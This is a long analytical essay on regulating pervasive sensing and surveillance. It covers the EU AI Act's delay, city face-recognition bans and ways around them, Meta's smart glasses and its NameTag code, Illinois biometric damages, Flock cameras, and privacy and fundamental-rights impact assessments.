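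The argument against the delay is that it will expose people to unchecked systems for longer, in some cases for much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amending law, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same version. If a company sells the first copy of its shoplifter software in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2031 without meeting the requirements. Under the old date, only versions sold before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those meant only for private shops have no such deadline.

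The exemption matters more for products that rarely change. A company that retrains its face-recognition model every few months may soon make a significant change and lose the exemption, while a camera with fixed software could remain in use and exempt for ten years. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system more accurate.

The case for some delay was strong, because duties that nobody can interpret or enforce protect few people. The case for exempting older systems was weaker, since lawmakers could have postponed the duties and still required those systems to comply eventually, as they did for public authorities. The duties will now begin on fixed dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers postpone them a second time.

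### San Francisco's ban and its aftermath

American cities have tried a simpler approach. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first to ban its police and other municipal departments from using face recognition. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the decision to an error by an automatic number-plate reader, which misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen. Six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

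San Francisco's ordinance made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition or any information obtained from it. It did not apply to private companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* reports that thirteen other cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine soon banned government use as well. Portland, Oregon, also restricted use by private businesses.

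EFF, a digital rights group that supports these bans, argues that police should not have face recognition even if it were completely accurate, because officers would be tempted to identify everyone at a protest. More accurate software would not answer this objection and might strengthen it. Police say the technology helps them find criminals and missing people, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*.

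The bans proved hard to enforce. The Washington Post reviewed police documents and reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* names a regional intelligence centre and the police in nearby Daly City among those who ran the searches, none of which produced a match. Austin's police made at least 13 requests after the city's 2020 ban, with more success, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

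San Francisco's wording seems to cover such requests, because a department that asks for a match is trying to obtain information from face recognition. Police elsewhere have read exceptions into the law. The Markup (2021) found that police in Madison, Wisconsin, thought they could use results supplied by businesses. In Massachusetts, Easthampton's police accepted results from other police forces but not from businesses, while Northampton's accepted both. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Northampton's ban contained no such exceptions. The Washington Post (2025) reported that police in New Orleans secretly monitored face-recognition cameras even though the city had restricted the technology.

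San Francisco has since partly reversed its policy. In March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the rules on police surveillance and, as SFist (2024) reported, opened the way to drones with face recognition. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) described a further proposal that the city's Board of Supervisors was due to consider, which would reduce oversight of surveillance technology. By November 2026, *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) presented the city as an example of expansion.

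Other cities have instead decided to remove or ban such cameras. San Diego's council voted in November 2026 to remove number-plate cameras and "smart streetlights" (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted eight to three to override the mayor's veto of a ban on the city's use of Flock Safety number-plate readers. The mayor called this "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" (Focal News, 2026, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*). The city's contract had already expired and its cameras had been off since August, so the ban's practical effect is to prevent the city from simply signing a new contract.

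### Clear bans and disputed labels

A ban is easy to apply because a city does not need engineers to test a system it is forbidden to use. It also suits harms that nobody can undo, such as the spread of scraped face images. But someone still has to check compliance. In San Francisco, journalists exposed the outside searches five years after the vote.

No one knows how much useful work these bans have prevented. Five searches without a match suggest San Francisco lost little, but officers may never have requested a search in many cases where one would have helped. Austin's experience suggests that bans can prevent useful work.

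Bans can also prevent the collection of evidence that might justify lifting them. Under the research exemptions, a laboratory may study emotion recognition with volunteers, but a company could not run a trial in a real workplace to find out whether the technology benefited its staff. The exceptions for live police searches should produce some evidence, because national authorities must report on them every year. The reports must include the number of requests decided by judges or other authorities and the results. They need not include how many people the software wrongly matched, which would be more useful for judging the ban.

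Risk classes are easier to adjust than bans. The two new bans required a full amending law, but the Commission can add a use to Annex III without one, provided that the Parliament and the Council do not object. The use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider whether people can realistically avoid the system and whether anyone can reverse the outcome, both of which are seriously difficult for bystanders. It can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks.

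This flexibility leads to arguments about how to classify particular systems. In the Commission's view, a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans is not "remote", because people actively step in front of it to get in. Cameras on the stadium's walls that identify offenders after an incident are remote and therefore high-risk. Yet banned fans do not really volunteer to be identified in either case. The Commission's high-risk examples also include an airport system that categorises travellers by features such as inferred ethnic origin. But the high-risk class covers only uses that the law permits, and Article 5 bans systems that categorise individuals to infer their race, so a manufacturer could reasonably be unsure whether such a system is high-risk or banned.

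A more serious weakness for pervasive sensing is that a system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider declares, while much of the harm comes from later uses. A motion sensor sold to reassure families is not high-risk. If a European council used AI to decide from the sensor's readings who qualified for home care, that would probably be a listed high-risk use, and under Article 25 a council that repurposed the system itself would take on the provider's duties. But the list includes pricing for life and health insurance and not for home insurance, so the insurer in Langheinrich's smart kitchen example could probably double the premium without entering the high-risk class. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes also have no duties as users under the AI Act, even if they point a camera at strangers.

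## Relying on existing law and acting after harm: the case of smart glasses

Where the AI Act does not stop people from filming strangers, other laws may still apply, including criminal laws against voyeurism and laws that allow civil claims for damages. These laws mostly take effect after a breach or harm, through penalties, lawsuits or orders. Thierer prefers this approach, but it deters people only if they expect to be caught, which is less likely when the camera looks like ordinary glasses.

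### From a hidden recording to a penalty

Before anyone pays a penalty, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a person or company, and prove it. The penalty must also be large enough to deter others.

WeMove Europe's petition *Don't let smart glasses secretly record us* (2026) describes a woman named Toluwa, whom a stranger recorded with Meta's smart glasses during what she thought was an ordinary conversation. She found out only when friends sent her the video, which by then had more than 200,000 views. If he had not published the video, she would probably never have known, so most cases that reach a court or regulator are likely to be ones in which the wearer published something.

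Tracing a recording to the wearer is difficult because a passer-by rarely knows the wearer's name, and the online account that posts it may not reveal that name. Proving a case is difficult because the evidence is usually on the wearer's phone or a company's servers. Even a victim with good evidence may spend more on a lawsuit than they are likely to recover.

Police can act quickly under existing law when people notice the recording. In August 2026, witnesses at a children's spray pool in Boston told police that a man was recording children with a phone and a pair of camera sunglasses. Police seized both devices, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), and in September he pleaded not guilty to 69 further charges. But he was allegedly using a phone as well, so the case is weak evidence that people would have noticed the glasses alone.

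A recording leads to a penalty only if the victim notices it, identifies who made it and can prove it, so the odds of each step multiply. If one victim in five notices a recording, half of those can identify who made it, and half of the remainder can prove it, one recording in twenty leads to a penalty (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05). Someone who gains $100 from each recording would profit on average unless the average penalty was at least $2,000. If only one victim in ten noticed, the penalty would have to be at least $4,000. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why better warnings, which help more victims notice, and higher damages can partly replace each other.

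### The recording light

Meta sells its AI glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Meta (2026) wrote in July that millions of people use them every day and called them one of the fastest-growing consumer products of our lifetimes. The glasses' main protection for bystanders is a white light on the front of the frame, which blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video. The wearer cannot switch it off. Meta points out that phones and action cameras have no such light. It rejected a warning sound because it thought one loud enough for bystanders to hear at a distance would be impractical.

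From the second generation of the glasses, covering the light disables the camera. Some owners then altered the hardware instead. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the light while leaving the camera working. In July 2026 Meta announced a mandatory update that disables the camera if the glasses detect physical tampering, according to Engadget's *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and takes legal action against sellers. Even so, *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026), an ITIF article, describes a black market in accessories that block the light without triggering the detection.

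A working light is also of limited use to people who do not know what it means. In HateAid's survey, most adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently distinguish smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid campaigns against the glasses, so its figures need independent confirmation. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, also warns in *Smart glasses* that such lights can be hard to see in some conditions and do not always show which features are active, and that a light alone does not satisfy the duty to inform people.

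Meta's promise about the light is fairly narrow. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that the company repeatedly describes the light as a signal that the glasses are capturing something "for your gallery". In its July explanation, Meta did not say whether the light also blinks when the AI assistant analyses a scene without saving a picture.

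### NameTag

A light can warn people that someone is filming them, but not that software is identifying them. In February 2026 The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Meta was developing face recognition for its glasses. One memo reportedly discussed a launch during a "dynamic political environment", when civil liberties groups would be busy with other concerns. At the end of March, 64 organisations sent Meta and several US authorities a letter opposing the plan, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it.

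On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of the system was already in Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had added much of the code as early as January and called the feature NameTag internally. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) summarises WIRED's findings.

NameTag used one AI model to detect faces in the camera's picture, another to crop them, and a third to turn each face into a biometric signature. Virtual Reality News reported EFF's finding that this signature was a list of 2,048 numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, so the app could compare a new face with a database on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. It could also crop, index and store unrecognised faces for later processing. Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition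 plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature did not appear to be active. Nobody has shown that it identified any bystander.

Meta first said that it could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". On 5 June, the day after WIRED's report, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. Three days later a spokesman called NameTag "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision. The company did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the report. Customers could not use NameTag, but Meta had put three recognition models on millions of phones, which goes well beyond discussing an idea.

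In *VICTORY*, EFF's Quintin and Alajaji (2026) treated the removal as a concession to public demands. Thierer could reasonably cite the removal too, since journalists exposed the code and Meta withdrew it within a day, without a new law. But the journalists could find the code only because it was on people's phones. If Meta had run the recognition on its own servers, they would have learned much less from the app.

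No authority ordered the removal either, so Meta could restore the feature. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued that the episode showed why privacy laws need strong enforcement. The state's House of Representatives had just unanimously passed a bill that would let individuals sue companies directly.

### Venue bans, lawsuits and five governments

While lawmakers debated, building owners made their own rules. By August 2026, British pubs, restaurants, theatres, private clubs and courtrooms had banned Meta's glasses, according to TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons*. New York's courts also bar visitors from wearing smart glasses. In September, Hamburg's parliament called for banning smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools. In November, the Dutch data protection authority urged venue owners to ban camera glasses through their house rules.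 It had examined six models and advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now.

A venue ban avoids most problems of proof, because door staff only have to spot the glasses, not prove that anyone recorded anything. But HateAid's survey suggests that many people cannot recognise smart glasses. Venue bans also do not cover the street, where bystanders have the least choice about whom they meet.

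Campaigners and consumer groups have instead taken legal action against the companies, which are much easier to trace than wearers. Soares describes several cases. In August, HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Germany against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. In November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban, arguing that buyers had not learned that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, require changes to existing pairs and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December 2026. The eyewear chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling the Ray-Ban model in its Dutch and Belgian shops.

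Five governments, those of Germany, France, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands, want the EU to take a common position on the glasses. They are concerned about face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told a meeting of EU ministers that the glasses' benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law, but expressed confidence in the existing rules. The five governments have a practical reason to want more than the existing rules, because if Dutch authorities restricted the glasses and neighbouring countries did not, people could still buy a pair across the border.

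### Two readings of existing law

On 13 October 2026, ITIF and the EDPB each published an analysis of how existing law applies to smart glasses. Ambrose's article for ITIF focuses on people who misuse the glasses, while the EDPB places much of the responsibility on the companies behind them.

Ambrose thinks new rules aimed at smart glasses are premature. All fifty American states already have laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s, and courtrooms that ban glasses also ban filming with phones. Ordinary cameras and camera phones caused similar alarm when they were new. For tampering, Ambrose suggests copying the federal ban on devices that jam GPS signals or police speed guns, and state bans on number-plate covers that defeat toll cameras. A comprehensive federal privacy law would then strengthen protection for all technologies.

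Banning tampering accessories is the most convincing of these proposals. It would place no burden on honest users, and sellers who advertise are easier to find than people who film secretly. But it would not help a bystander who fails to notice an intact light.

The recording laws are a weaker answer, because most American states let a participant in a conversation record it without telling the others. The man who filmed Toluwa could have lawfully recorded their conversation in most of the country. Ambrose also argues that people could just as easily livestream from a phone, which has no warning light. That is true of a phone in a shirt pocket, but filming a face normally means holding the phone up. The comprehensive privacy law does not exist yet, so this part of the case for existing law depends on Congress passing a new one.

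The GDPR's household exemption excludes purely personal or household activities from the law. Without it, a parent who filmed a birthday party might owe every guest a formal privacy notice. According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the exemption covers a wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. It ends when the wearer posts the video on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes.

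The EDPB wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly and cites *Ryneš*, a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, a homeowner's security camera also filmed the public street, and the court held that this was not a purely household activity. Someone walking through a town in camera glasses films little except public space, so the ruling could mean that the exemption rarely applies outdoors. The EDPB does not go that far and says that whether the exemption applies depends on the circumstances of each case.

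A wearer outside the exemption is usually a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Controllers must comply with the whole law, including the duty to inform people. The manufacturer or AI provider can also be a controller, alongside the wearer or instead. If a tourist in a café asks the glasses to describe the room, the assistant may analyse a picture that includes other customers. The tourist may well be exempt, but the company that analyses the picture can be a controller, because the exemption covers only the tourist's private activity.

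Companies that are controllers should not rely on wearers to inform bystanders, because the GDPR imposes that duty on each controller. Also, if the company could leave the notice to the tourist, who has no duty under the GDPR to tell anyone, nobody would have to inform the other customers.

An ordinary privacy notice would not help, because the company has no contact with those customers, who will not read its website. The EDPB therefore wants warnings in the product itself. SmarterArticles lists the EDPB's suggestions, including lights visible in many conditions, a shutter sound, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who opt in, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. The glasses should not be able to record while something covers the indicator. The EDPB notes that bystanders could mistake a white light for a reflection or sun glare. In the announcement, EDPB chair Anu Talus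 said that warnings should be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date".

Warnings would not solve the problem of consent. The EDPB considers it difficult to get valid consent from strangers, and consent given after the recording does not count. A company could rely on legitimate interest instead, but this would be hard to justify for commercial uses, such as AI training, that go beyond the service the wearer requested.

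The statement has limited practical force. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, explains that it is preliminary, names no manufacturer and binds no particular company. National authorities would have to apply its reasoning in individual cases. The reasoning is also weaker for glasses that only save a video to the wearer's phone, because a manufacturer that never handles the footage may not be a controller, and the GDPR encourages but does not require product makers to design for privacy. If the wearer is also exempt, the bystander may have to rely on criminal or civil law.

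For connected glasses, however, the EDPB sensibly places the duty on companies such as Meta. A regulator can find Meta far more easily than an anonymous wearer, and Meta's July update shows that the company can change how its glasses work after people have bought them.

### Blind wearers and blind bystanders

Smart glasses are particularly useful to blind people and people with low vision, who can use them to identify objects or detect hazards without holding a phone. Ambrose and the EDPB both recognise these benefits. A brighter recording light would not make the glasses less useful to them, but a ban in pubs or theatres could deprive them of an aid they depend on. Venues could make an exception, though staff would then have to ask customers about their disabilities.

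A recording light is useless to blind bystanders. The EDPB raises this problem, and Meta left it unsolved when it rejected a loud warning sound. However, such a sound might annoy or embarrass a blind wearer who uses the camera all day.

Face recognition could also help a blind person know when a friend enters the room. A system that recognised only friends who had agreed to it would provide much of this benefit without storing strangers' faces, whereas NameTag's code could have stored them. Meta did not tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind users.

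### Illinois: a price for every face

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the strongest American model for making companies pay after they cause harm. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Anyone whose rights under the Act are violated can sue the company for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual losses if these are higher. The court can also order the company to pay their legal fees.

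The consent rule is a prior control, but private lawsuits enforce it, and these lawsuits remove several obstacles that hidden sensing creates. Because damages are fixed, nobody has to put a price on an unwanted face scan. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), which concerned a teenager's thumbprint taken at an amusement park, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a victim need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. In a class action, one person who notices a violation can sue on behalf of thousands who did not. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle such a case over software that scanned faces in photos and suggested whom to tag.

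The size of the risk depends heavily on how courts count violations. In a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The court said that judges could award less and suggested that legislators clarify the law. They did so in August 2024, limiting each person to at most one award when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from them by the same method.

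For a company that unlawfully scans 1,000 people 100 times each, the change reduces the maximum fixed damages by a factor of 100:

| Counting method | Violations | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan, before the amendment | 100,000 | $100 million | $500 million |
| Per person, since August 2024 | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

The old count could produce absurd results. An employee who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 working days could claim at least $1 million for 1,000 violations, even if the scans caused no measurable loss. But under the new count, a company that has unlawfully scanned someone owes no additional fixed damages for scanning the same person again.

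The amendment matters less for smart glasses than for time clocks, because a wearer keeps meeting new people. A company that unlawfully scanned a million strangers in Illinois would still risk $1 billion in damages at the lower rate. Public authorities can obtain similar sums without private lawsuits. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a case under it.

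The Illinois law also has gaps. It does not treat a photograph as biometric data, so it would not have helped Toluwa unless someone had scanned her face from the video. A company may also avoid liability by storing data on a customer's device. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on users' devices, under their control. Meta could have made the same argument about NameTag's database, although Apple's customers had chosen to register their faces and a bystander would not have.

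Liability can keep products off the market too. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognises the faces of people around it. People there could not buy a toy that most of them would have used harmlessly at home, though their visitors also avoided having their faces scanned.

### Flock: cameras first, objections later

Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras is an example of a sensing technology that spread before the public had properly debated it. *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, recounts the company's history. Three former Georgia Tech students founded it in Atlanta in 2017, after one of them called the police about car break-ins near his home and learned that they could do nothing without the thieves' number plates. Their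 first camera was a phone with a solar panel, fixed to a lamp post. They sold the system to residents' associations and, from 2020, to local police.

By 2026 Flock had a total of 120,000 cameras, with some in every state except Alaska, and contracts with 7,000 police departments, about 40% of the national total. The cameras record number plates and can also identify a car's make, model and colour, a sticker on its bumper or damage to its bodywork. Flock keeps the data for thirty days, during which a police department can search it across the national network.

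At first Flock installed cameras without asking for permits, sometimes on country roads where nobody expected surveillance, which led to trouble with transport departments. It now chooses sites with its customers and applies for permission. But each permit covers only one location, and the system's most intrusive feature is that it connects thousands of cameras. A town that approved ten cameras to catch car thieves was also helping to build a national record of where people drive.

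Reports of misuse multiplied in 2026, and some of Flock's customers ended their contracts. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, had already abandoned a planned partnership with Flock in February, after a Super Bowl advertisement raised fears of face recognition. These reversals count against a strict reading of the Collingridge dilemma, because they show that people can still object effectively after a technology has spread. Flock's cameras are probably easier to remove than smart glasses, because a city council can end a single contract, while the glasses belong to millions of individuals. But leaving the network only partly protects a town's residents, because cameras in neighbouring towns still record their cars.

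## Impact assessments: examining a system before it is used

An impact assessment is supposed to start the debate about a system like Flock's before any cameras are installed. Before using a system, an organisation describes its plan in writing, works out how the system could affect people and decides what to change. This is a compromise between precaution and permissionless innovation, because the organisation must examine the possible harms before it starts but doesn't have to prove that the system is harmless. The assessment's effect depends largely on who else reads it and whether any of them can stop the project.

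### Radio tags: an early test

In an early European attempt at impact assessment, the European Commission recommended in May 2009 that organisations assess how a radio-frequency tagging system would affect privacy before using it. They were to give the assessment to the responsible authority at least six weeks before the system was used. The Commission left industry to develop the method, consulting civil society and then seeking endorsement from Europe's privacy regulators.

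The Commission wanted shops to deactivate tags at the till unless the customer agreed to keep them working. But a shop could leave the tags active without the customer's agreement if the shop's own assessment concluded that they were unlikely to threaten privacy.

Industry submitted a first draft in March 2010, and the regulators declined to endorse it that July. The draft called for companies to identify risks but included no clear method for assessing them. It also neglected what happens after a tagged coat leaves the shop, when a stranger with a tag reader can pick up the coat's number and recognise it again elsewhere. The regulators endorsed a revised version in February 2011, and industry representatives signed it in April.

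Under the final framework, a company first asked whether its system handled personal data and whether people would carry the tags. A warehouse that tagged only pallets needed no further assessment. If people carried the tags but the system held no personal data, a short assessment was enough. Any system with personal data needed a full assessment, in which the company estimated the likelihood and severity of each risk, chose safeguards and recorded any remaining risk.

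The rejection improved the method, but the regulators could not likewise reject the assessments that companies then wrote. The Commission's recommendation was not binding, and few completed assessments became public, so it is hard to tell whether the framework changed any products. European standards bodies turned the framework into a technical standard in 2014. Four years later, the GDPR made assessments compulsory for a much wider range of technologies.

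### What the GDPR requires

Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), set out the current rules. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its plans are likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of plan always require one:

- automated evaluation of people, such as profiling, that is systematic and extensive and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
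- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

For other plans, European regulators have published nine warning signs, including new technology, vulnerable people and the combining of data sets. A plan with two of these signs usually requires an assessment. A council that put motion sensors in the homes of frail residents would probably meet that test, but a homeowner who used the same sensor to switch on a lamp would not.

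In the assessment, the organisation must describe the planned processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. These measures must take account of "other persons concerned" as well as the people whose data the organisation uses. One assessment can cover several similar systems, so a railway company could write a single assessment for the cameras in all its stations.

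If the organisation has a data protection officer, an internal adviser on privacy law, it must seek that officer's advice. It must consult the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", and it may limit this consultation to protect commercial interests or security. A railway company might well consult a passengers' association, but nobody represents everyone who walks through a station.

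The organisation must consult the regulator before starting if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this would cover almost every assessment, since only high-risk plans need one. Regulators interpret it more narrowly, to mean that organisations must consult them if the risk remains high despite the planned safeguards. An organisation that rates its remaining risk as moderate can therefore go ahead without consulting anyone outside.

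If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for a complex case. It can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. National law may also require the regulator's permission to process data for tasks in the public interest, such as public health.

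### Four true alerts and fifty false ones

Suppose a railway company wants to check the face of everyone entering a station against a list of people wanted for attacking its staff. If the police ran the search, the AI Act's limits on live identification would also apply. Each day 50,000 people pass the cameras, and five are on the list. The software detects 80% of the people on the list and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else.

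The software will find 80% of the 5 wanted people who pass through each day, or 4 people. It will also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 49,995 innocent passengers, or about 50 people, so only 4 of the 54 alerts, about 7%, will be right. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9% of innocent passengers. But because nearly everyone in the station is innocent, the remaining 0.1% far outnumber the people the company is looking for.

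This changes the judgement of proportionality. Staff would deal with about twelve innocent people for each attacker they found, or some 18,000 a year, which weakens the case for the system even though it finds four in five attackers. How serious that is depends on what follows an alert. A guard who compares two photographs and dismisses the match has done little harm, but officers who act on the alert immediately could repeat what happened to Denise Green in San Francisco.

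The company also has to consider less intrusive ways to protect its staff. It could give guards photographs of the wanted people, search recordings only after an attack, put more staff on late trains or run the cameras only when it expects a particular person. If guards with photographs would recognise two of the five people anyway, the cameras would add only two finds a day, with 25 false alerts for each one. An assessment that compares the cameras only with doing nothing would not show this.

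Another option is to set the software to require a closer match before it raises an alert. The table shows how a stricter setting might change the result, and what would happen if only one wanted person came through each day.

| Scenario | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Stricter setting: 60% detection, 0.01% false alerts | 3 | 5 | 38% |
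| Original setting, one wanted person a day | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

At the stricter setting, the company misses one more attacker a day and spares about 45 innocent people an alert. Engineers can measure both effects, but they cannot decide whether the exchange is worthwhile.

False-alert rates vary widely in practice. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials by London's Metropolitan Police and, in their 2019 report, could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In 2025 the same force reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned over a year. At that rate, the station would have about one false alert every six days, and roughly 96% of its alerts would be right. The company would still scan 12,500 faces for each wanted person it found, so the objection to scanning everyone would remain even if the objection about mistakes largely disappeared.

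The length of the list also matters, because the software compares every passer-by with every person on it. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested police software in 2023, it measured about one false alert per 60,000 faces with a list of 1,000 people, and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000. If the railway company later added fare dodgers to its list, the original calculation would no longer hold. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes, but the company has to notice the change.

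### The AI Act's extra assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The organisation that uses the system must write the assessment, because the manufacturer may not know where its cameras will be installed. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain.

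This duty mainly covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so it would probably include the railway. It also covers organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket that scans customers' faces to identify shoplifters normally does not have this duty, even though its system is high-risk. It would still need a data protection impact assessment.

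The organisation must report the results to the authority that supervises AI systems, but it does not need that authority's approval. Article 27 also does not require the organisation to consult the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers, discusses their participation but is not official EU guidance.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the duty begins on 2 December 2027. It also describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averages. This is sensible because an average could hide a grave effect on one right among trivial effects on ten others.

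Organisations may build on a data protection assessment they have already written. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one form, which is 64 pages long when blank. The European Commission has also drafted a questionnaire for Article 27 and asked for comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A template can help a small public body remember what to consider, but it cannot settle what the law left vague. Novelli and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Novelli et al. on Conceptual Sandboxes* (2026), use Article 27 as an example of drafting that postpones decisions about key concepts and so makes the law harder to apply.

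### When a city council has to vote

Some American cities and counties give elected politicians the final decision on whether a department may buy or use a surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California passed the first ordinance of this kind in 2016, and Oakland and San Francisco followed in 2018 and 2019. The police or other department must first publish a report on what the technology does, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties, and propose rules for using it. The politicians then vote in public, and the department must report every year on how it used the technology.

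Oakland also has a standing Privacy Advisory Commission, which examines proposals before they reach the council. The council may approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. Under these rules, a city that wanted the station's cameras would have to explain publicly why giving the guards photographs would not be enough.

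| Assessment | Who writes it | Who sees it before use | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | The organisation planning the processing | Its data protection officer, if it has one; the regulator if the risk remains high | The organisation, or the regulator if the plan would break the law |
| AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services | The supervising authority, which receives the results | The organisation; the authority has no approval step but can act against breaches |
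| City surveillance ordinance | The city department | The public and the council | The council, by refusing approval |

Surveillance ordinances bind city departments but not shops, landlords or people who wear camera glasses. Requiring a council vote doesn't guarantee restraint either, since a council can approve an intrusive system that most residents want, even if it mainly affects a minority. But with a vote, opponents know when the decision will be made, have a document to examine, and can vote out the politicians responsible. San Diego has had a surveillance ordinance since 2022, and its council decided in November 2026 to remove the city's number-plate cameras.

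San Francisco shows why the timing of a review matters. Under the city's original ordinance, the police needed approval from the Board of Supervisors before they could start using a new surveillance technology. Proposition E, which voters approved in 2024, lets them use it for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, and then continue unless the board objects. By then, the police have bought the equipment and trained officers to use it.

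### Bridges v South Wales Police

The best-known court ruling on an assessment of sensing technology concerns the use of live face recognition by South Wales Police. The force used cameras on vans to compare passers-by with a watch list, and almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued because the cameras had probably scanned him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but the English Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020.

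The police had written a data protection impact assessment, but the court found it inadequate. The assessment assumed that the scanning did not violate the right to private life. The court held that it did, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The assessment had therefore not properly examined the risks or proposed measures to deal with them.

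The force had also breached its duty to consider equality. It had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or members of ethnic minorities, either through its own checks or through independent tests. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential, but the court did not accept that this excused the police. A public body that cannot get the information it needs for an assessment may therefore have to choose another supplier.

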